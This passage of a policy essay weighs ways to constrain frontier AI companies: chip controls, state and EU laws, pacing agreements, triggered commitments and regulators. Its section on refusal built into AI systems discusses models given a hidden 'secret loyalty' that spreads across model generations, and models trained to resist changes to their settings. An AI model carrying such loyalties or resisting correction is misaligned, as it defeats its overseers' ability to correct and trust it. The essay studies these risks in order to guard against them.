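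The US government has used this leverage mostly against China. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this rented access completely. Losing access to chips can therefore hurt a company even if it has all the researchers it wants. But the Commerce Department can loosen the rule without asking Congress, and no similar rule limits how much computing power an American company may use.

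Several governments share control over the chip supply. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines, and Taiwan has authority over TSMC's factories. No AI company can win over all of these governments just by pleasing the US government. But the United States could not promise another country that it would hold back chips unless the other suppliers cooperated.

Officials enforcing a chip rule need to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. If it answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot make the round trip faster than light. That would rule out mainland China. The location check would not show who was using the chip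 over the internet, so the government also needed a rule on remote access.

Under an international agreement to slow AI development, inspectors would also need to check what the chips were doing. They could compare factory sales with the chips they found in declared data centres, watch for large unexplained uses of electricity, and examine records of the work. They would not have to find every chip, because a large training run takes longer on fewer chips, and someone might report it in that time. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take about a month on 100,000 chips if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. On 10,000 chips it would take more than nine months.

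This gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, two years later 10,000 hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about 32 days. Negotiators would therefore need a limit that fell over time, or a body with authority to lower it. Automated AI research would make the problem worse by finding such efficiencies faster.

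Stockpiles and new factories outside the suppliers' control also weaken chip leverage. The suppliers may also come to share the companies' interests, which would weaken it further. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of its payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google, another supplier, bought about $10 billion. A supplier that cuts off a customer it partly owns loses sales and lowers the value of its own shares. Governments would probably have to order the cutoff, and they could come to depend on the same customer for their defence.

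### Agreements between rivals

Companies could also bind one another. On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California safety laws asked frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) call coordinated efforts of this kind "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe, even though their own laws address the same danger. They say the framework would not replace government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

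The companies could enforce a framework like this without staff or customers, because each could respond to a rival's cheating by speeding up again. That threat works while no company is far ahead. If one automated its research first and got two years ahead, it would have little to fear from rivals that resumed racing. Verification would show that the leader had broken the agreement, but someone other than its rivals would have to enforce it.

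Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. A signed pacing framework would be much stronger evidence. Safety may not be a good enough defence. In 1978, a professional society argued that its ban on competitive bidding between engineers kept buildings safe. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence because a group may not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Companies that lose a suit like the subscribers' can owe three times the damage they caused.

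Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results, but officials can withdraw it. The companies' safest course is to ask for a law together, because US courts generally protect joint appeals to the government, and a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

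Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to Hassabis's July essay, which took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as its model. The authority has real power over American stockbrokers because federal law makes nearly all of them join, and it can fine or expel them. An AI version that companies were free to leave would be closer to the White House accord. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, proposed instead that rivals, including Chinese companies, test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and a reason to look hard for them, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

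### Refusal built into AI systems

All of these arrangements rely on people who can refuse. Forethought suggests giving the AI systems that replace these people some of the same ability. Developers would write rules against helping with a coup and train their systems to follow them. The systems would also obey the law. Those used for AI research would refuse to help anyone bypass security or give a new model a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim of serving one person or group.

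The developer would control what a model refuses to do. Company executives decide what rules the model learns, and a small technical team carries out the training. Anthropic's trustees do not approve individual refusals, as Popular AI explains, and can only choose most of the directors who oversee the executives. A government could require refusal in the systems it buys or allows to be sold, but a government planning to seize power would not enforce that requirement on itself.

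Human refusal is harder to switch off than an AI model's. Any of a thousand soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd might refuse, whereas a thousand copies of one model share the same training. A developer also has to build the refusal into every new model, so in practice it lapses within months if the developer stops doing so. Forethought warns that once AI systems do most of the training, a chief executive could have them build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then pass it on to the one after.

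Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, so it recommends spreading control among more people and organizations. Developers would publish their rules, let outsiders check AI models for secret loyalties, and keep security tight enough that even senior executives could not access a model without the restrictions. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

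Having several suppliers of AI systems can raise the risk of a coup as well as lower it. Suppose a military has three suppliers, and a plotter has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each. If the plotter needs all three, the chance of corrupting them all is only 0.1 per cent. But if one supplier's systems are enough for a coup while the rest do nothing, the chance of getting at least one is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if there were only one supplier. The uncorrupted systems would therefore have to defend the lawful government as well as refuse to join the plot, and many people would be uneasy about giving AI systems that instruction.

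"Follow the law" is also a weaker rule than it sounds. Congress and the parliaments of India and Zimbabwe removed protections mostly by lawful means, and a system that obeyed the law would have had no reason to refuse to help them. When India's President withdrew recognition from every prince in 1970, a law-abiding system would have had to decide whether the order was valid months before the Supreme Court did. Obeying until a court ruled would offer little protection against someone who moved fast, but if the system relied on its own judgement, a mistake could stop a legitimate government from working.

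A developer could make the setting more durable by training its systems to resist any change to it. But then nobody could easily correct a bad rule, and developers generally want to be able to correct their models. A better option might be to require a second body, such as a court or an independent trust, to approve any change. Like the entrenchment of a constitution, this would depend on the second body being able to stop a change it had not approved.

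### The instruments compared

In the table, a company counts as needing no staff or customers if AI does its work and the company can pay its bills without selling to the public. The company might still need chips, electricity and legal permission to operate.

| Instrument | Who can revoke it | Who enforces it | Does the enforcer rely on the company? | Does it expire? | Would it work if the company needed no staff or customers? |
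|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's parliament and governments, on a proposal from the Commission | European Commission | Not for money, but Europe uses its models | No | Weakly, since the penalties depend on sales |
| California and New York laws | State legislatures with the governor; Congress | State attorneys general | Partly, through taxes | No | Main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
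| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Congress, once passed | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 | Possibly, because it covers development |
| White House accord | Any company that signed | Nobody, apart from political pressure | Yes, the administration wants American AI to lead | No end date | Only if a president insisted |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Trustees, through the directors they elect | Not for money | No | Yes, if the AI systems follow the board |
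| Anthropic's founders' share | The founders, by leaving | The founders | They run the company | When fewer than three remain for 90 days | Yes, but it protects the founders' control, not the public |
| OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI and the attorneys general, by agreement | Attorneys general and the foundation | Partly, through taxes and shared directors | No end date for the foundation's control | Partly, since blocking a release would matter less |
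| Outside assessors | The company | Nobody; assessors can only publish | Yes, for access | When the agreement ends | Only while the company lets them in |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Partly, since it also wants American companies to win | No | Yes, against Chinese companies that need the chips |
| Chip location checks (proposed) | Congress, once passed | Commerce Department | Partly | The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 | Yes, but they show only where a chip is |
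| International compute agreement (proposed) | Any state that withdraws | Inspectors and the states that supply chips | Increasingly, if states rely on its AI | Depends on the text | Yes, while it needs chips from others |
| Joint pacing framework (proposed) | Any company that leaves | Rival companies | No, they compete with it | Depends on the text | Yes, while rivals are close behind |
| Refusal built into AI systems | Whoever controls training | The AI systems | Entirely | With each new model | Yes, unless someone changes the setting |

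## The dispute over acting early

Most of the instruments that could bind an AI company with no staff or customers do not exist yet, and someone would have to secure them. Some people think this must happen within a year or two, while researchers, voters and governments can still withhold something AI companies need. Others expect rules written that quickly to cover the wrong things and to be hard to correct.

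### The twelve-month claim

The shortest deadline comes from the venture investor Dempsey, who posts as mhdempsey. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, written around the start of March 2026, he argued that AI companies' dependence on their researchers was the last real check on them besides computing power. In his view, customers had shown little interest in paying for safety, and the companies were dropping their own commitments. He expected researchers to lose leverage as AI learned to do more of a junior safety researcher's job. OpenAI and Anthropic were also likely to go public and answer to investors who cared mostly about growth.

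Dempsey wanted people to spend the remaining time making safety profitable, for example by writing safety requirements into service contracts, product certification and liability rules. A company would then lose money by dropping its safeguards, no matter who worked there.

One commenter replied that safety researchers had no leverage to lose, and would already have used any they had. Another suspected that companies paid for safety research mainly to please their best model-builders, so little would change until AI replaced those people, and by then it would be too late. A third said that researchers did have leverage. On mhdempsey's newsletter, one reader wanted to bet against the deadline.

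The sceptics are right that safety teams have little leverage when they act alone. OpenAI's alignment team reportedly never got most of the computing power it was promised, but the staff as a whole got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive within days of his firing. Safety researchers therefore seem to have leverage mainly when the people who build the models join them.

Dempsey told a reader that the twelve-month figure, which nobody had calculated, was "a barometer", and he tied it largely to the share sales. Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November, about nine months after his post, and ten days later the company postponed its next models. The postponement counts against the idea that a listing ends restraint at once, but a few weeks of trading are weak evidence of what shareholders will tolerate over several years.

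### OpenAI's policy window

On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also wrote that policymakers had limited time to set durable safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions that govern it (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support.

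Lehane is worried about slow institutions. A regulator with strong legal powers can still be too slow, and more staff and money would help it. Dempsey is worried about lost leverage. Extra staff and money would help much less if legislators no longer had a reason to use the regulator against a company they relied on.

A company that asks for fast regulation also has an interest in what the rules say, and it can shape them more easily while few legislators understand the subject. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them, when most of the work was done. Still, Lehane asked for independent assessments and for a duty to tell outsiders when a model breaks into their systems. Both would place some burden on OpenAI, and it would find them awkward to oppose after asking for them in public. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

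### Taxing AI before governments stop needing workers

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that governments must tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They propose a surcharge on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged customers for tokens.

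They borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

(1 − *α*) / [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent when owners of capital receive 40 per cent of income, and about 10 per cent when they receive 90 per cent.

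Critics could object that a token tax would drive AI companies abroad or keep useful AI too expensive. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could pass the tax now but start collecting it only once AI profits are very large. The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, since the EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

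But a token tax would protect the government's income, which is different from protecting citizens' hold over the government. A state funded by token taxes would have much the same incentives as one funded by oil. The law would also have to settle who receives the money, and citizens would need some way to enforce that later. The proposal exempts AI services sold to other businesses, and a company that used its models only for its own research would owe no tax.

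### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the main problem with early rules, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

If the EU had passed the first draft of its AI Act within a year, it would have had a strict law that largely missed today's frontier companies. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the rules for such models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

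Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. That is good advice when everyone involved will still have a say later. But if the public can easily correct a rule, a company that has since grown more powerful may be able to remove it just as easily.

Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a good rule is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −4. A rule passed today has a 50 per cent chance of being good, so it is worth 3 on average. A rule written two years from now has a 90 per cent chance of being good, so it is worth 8.6 on average if it passes. Waiting is better only if supporters have more than about a 35 per cent chance of still being able to pass it.

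If people could later turn half of the bad early rules into good ones, acting today would be worth 6.5. Waiting would then need a 76 per cent chance of success to match that. In this example, the case for acting early depends heavily on whether supporters can later correct bad rules.

Entrenching a rule makes it harder to fix and can also favour established companies. A rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's sales, at its third-quarter rate of revenue, but 20 per cent of sales at a company with $100 million a year. Lehane says that federal rules should avoid entrenching incumbents and cover only the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. That would spare small competitors, as the revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws already do.

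### Whether public leverage will rise first

The public may have more leverage in a few years than it has now. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Andrew Hall of Stanford warns of "jobless prosperity", in which huge job losses during an economic boom lead to a populist backlash against AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think a backlash against job losses from automation could lead to an international ban on frontier AI research. Unions and small businesses would join a cause that safety campaigners have struggled to make popular. The job losses would have to be fast, because when they are gradual, some people find new work, governments calm others with small concessions, and many blame themselves for not retraining. They conclude that opponents of advanced AI might do better, in the short run, to let automation speed up.

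Proponents of encouraging job losses admit that the tactic is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power. Campaigners who used it would also have little credibility with the people who lost their jobs.

A backlash might also come too late if companies build dangerous models before employers have replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will keep investing only if they see products that sell, so they expect job losses to come first. Their argument assumes that companies will continue to sell their best models. If companies kept those models for internal research, the public would be reacting to much less capable systems.

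Even a strong backlash might not last. People who have lost their jobs can vote and protest, but they can no longer strike. In the franchise model, a group with a brief opportunity should ask for control instead of payments. Campaigners who expect a backlash therefore still have reason to work now, so that they have a draft law and allies in the legislature ready when it comes.

### How long institutions might hold

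Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that institutions would collapse as soon as people lost their economic leverage. In *AI & Jobs*, he rejects two views. On the "thin veneer" view, democracy and welfare rest on workers' power to withhold their labour, so they would fail soon after AI took over the work. On the "deep utopia" view, people care enough about one another to share the wealth that AI creates, as the long growth of welfare spending suggests.

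Leicht proposes a "thick veneer", in which laws, taxes and habits of charity would continue for some time after full automation because societies are slow to change their arrangements. They would then decay as the norms behind them weakened. People support welfare today partly because most work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help. The few who still had power after full automation might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Leicht points out that the United States cut foreign aid even though the sums were small and the reported benefits large.

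Some of the historical protections did last for a while. India's princes kept their payments for 21 years after they handed over their states, and American railways still employed firemen 22 years after arbitrators found most of them unnecessary. But those societies still needed nearly everyone else, so these cases may overstate how long a society would keep its promises after full automation.

If Leicht is right, people would not lose everything on the day AI could do their jobs. Legislators might still answer to voters out of habit, which would give reformers some extra time to pass laws. But inertia only preserves rules that already exist. Slow decay would also come with few warnings, and people would need leverage to rebuild whatever had decayed. Leicht therefore recommends caution even to those who are fairly optimistic.

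Company policies are much easier to abandon than national institutions. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, although the company needed its researchers throughout. The extra time Leicht describes is therefore a better reason to delay a constitutional change than to leave safety to the companies' own policies.

Leicht considers full automation unlikely in the foreseeable future. He mostly prefers strengthening institutions to slowing AI, because he thinks an attempt to halt AI research would fail politically. But he would hold back automation that outpaced institutions' ability to adapt.

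### Comparing lead times

The table compares how long several rules took with the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led.

| Change | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, up to enforcement against general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | Due January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
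| White House accord, up to minimum internal standards | Signed September 2026 | Due January 2027 | 4 months |
| AI-led share of Anthropic's research, from under 1 to 26 per cent | February 2026 | August 2026 | 6 months |

The EU's timetable is ten times as long as six months. California was faster partly because legislators had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The state took almost two years if the count starts when that bill was introduced. The White House accord is the only rule in the table that took less than six months, and it isn't binding on companies.

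Anthropic's two figures are too few to show how much time is left, because very different curves fit both. The next table treats "under 1 per cent" as exactly 1 per cent.

| Assumed pattern | AI leads half of the research | AI leads 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of percentage points each month | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| S-curve, fast in the middle and slow at both ends | October 2026 | January 2027 |
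| Constant doubling time | September 2026 | October 2026 |

The share cannot have kept doubling at a constant rate, because it would have passed 100 per cent by November. The data do not show which of the other patterns is closer, or whether progress will stall at 40 per cent because the remaining tasks are harder. Claude rated the tasks. According to IT之家, they came from Anthropic's records for July 2026, so they leave out any new kinds of work that people take up after AI takes over the old ones.

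Forecasts can also underestimate the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's overall acceleration was a factor of about 2, most of which it attributed to AI.

A federal bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028. If AI were doing most AI research by then, researchers would already have lost much of their leverage. If automation took another ten years, legislators would have time to amend the bill or drop it. It therefore makes sense to start now, even if fast automation is unlikely.

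### Commitments triggered by events

A *triggered commitment* takes effect only when a measured event occurs. A company may accept such a commitment more readily than an immediate limit, because it gives up nothing until then and may not expect the event to happen. In an essay on jobless prosperity, Hall suggests that AI companies could promise to share profits and compensate workers only if unemployment reaches a certain level. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, calls the essay the sharpest take on whether the companies' offers to the public can work as a social contract.

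Anthropic's safety framework already has triggers, and the one for automated AI research shows how hard it is to tell when a trigger has been reached. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it requires Anthropic to see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it. Later that month, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold.

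METR, an outside reviewer, had also questioned Anthropic's earlier judgements. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the company's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

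Tests can also stop being useful before a trigger is reached. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had *saturated*, meaning models did too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for misuse.

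In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but to act as if they had crossed it if a model is obviously dangerous. If that is right, the threshold adds little to a company's own judgement. A company that no longer needed its staff or the public could also stop collecting the data that shows whether it has crossed the threshold, or withhold it.

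One remedy is to make an assumption unfavorable to the company when data are missing. Irwin and colleagues, borrowing from Norway's oil taxes, want tax officials to charge a standard rate if they cannot verify how many tokens a company has sold. A safety law could similarly treat a company as having crossed a threshold unless the company proved otherwise to an independent assessor. When a reader asked what would stop companies from disguising job losses under Hall's unemployment trigger, Hall answered that the government should improve its own employment data, and that cryptography might be able to prove that companies' usage records were complete.

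Using several outside measures would make a trigger harder to avoid. Suppose three measures each have an independent 70 per cent chance of detecting that a company has crossed the threshold. If any one of them can set off the trigger, the chance of detection is 97 per cent. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent. The company would use every false alarm to argue for abolishing the trigger.

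The threshold also has to be low, because if a safeguard started only when AI led 90 per cent of research, few researchers would be left to insist on it. Anthropic would have crossed a threshold of 10 per cent between February and August 2026, while it was still competing for staff.

### Fixed procedures with adjustable thresholds

Legislators can also fix who decides and by what vote, and leave the numbers to be set later. The European Commission can update the computing threshold used to identify the riskiest models without a new law, although the EU's parliament or governments can block the change. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

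A company could exploit this arrangement by preventing changes to the threshold. As training gets more efficient, a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the dangerous models. The company could also lobby for friendly appointments to the body that sets the threshold.

Legislators could make it easier to tighten the threshold than to loosen it. A five-member board might need three votes to lower it and four to raise it. But two empty seats and one member friendly to the companies would then be enough to prevent any tightening. It would be safer for the threshold to fall automatically each year unless four members voted to stop it, so that the rule would keep getting stricter even if the board were paralysed. Eventually such a threshold might cover universities and small firms that posed little danger, and their complaints would give the largest companies allies in a campaign for repeal.

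### Creating the enforcer before the rules

People can often agree more easily that someone should supervise an industry than on what the supervisor should require. SB 813, one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed, sets out how the state would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's June proposal for an optional pause, which followed similar reasoning because it left open when to pause.

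New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal started out weak and became much stronger, but it gained its power over historical claims while Māori political influence was growing. A body due to receive its powers only after its supporters have lost their leverage may never get them.

Opponents can also disable an agency without abolishing it. The US Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to make most enforcement decisions, and it had only three for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020. An AI regulator would be harder to disable if its members stayed until their successors took office and a levy on companies paid for its work. The levy would have to be based on something other than sales, such as computing power, in case companies stopped selling.

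In 1984, Congress tightened the law on hazardous waste in a way that discouraged delay. It set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards, and made land disposal of the waste illegal if the agency missed the final one. Companies that might otherwise have tried to stall the standards now had a reason to want them finished. An AI law could do the same by banning training runs above a certain size from a fixed date unless the regulator had issued safety standards by then. A powerful company could still persuade Congress to repeal the ban, or press the regulator to issue very weak standards just before the deadline. But Congress or the regulator would have to act in public, and opponents could challenge weak standards in court.
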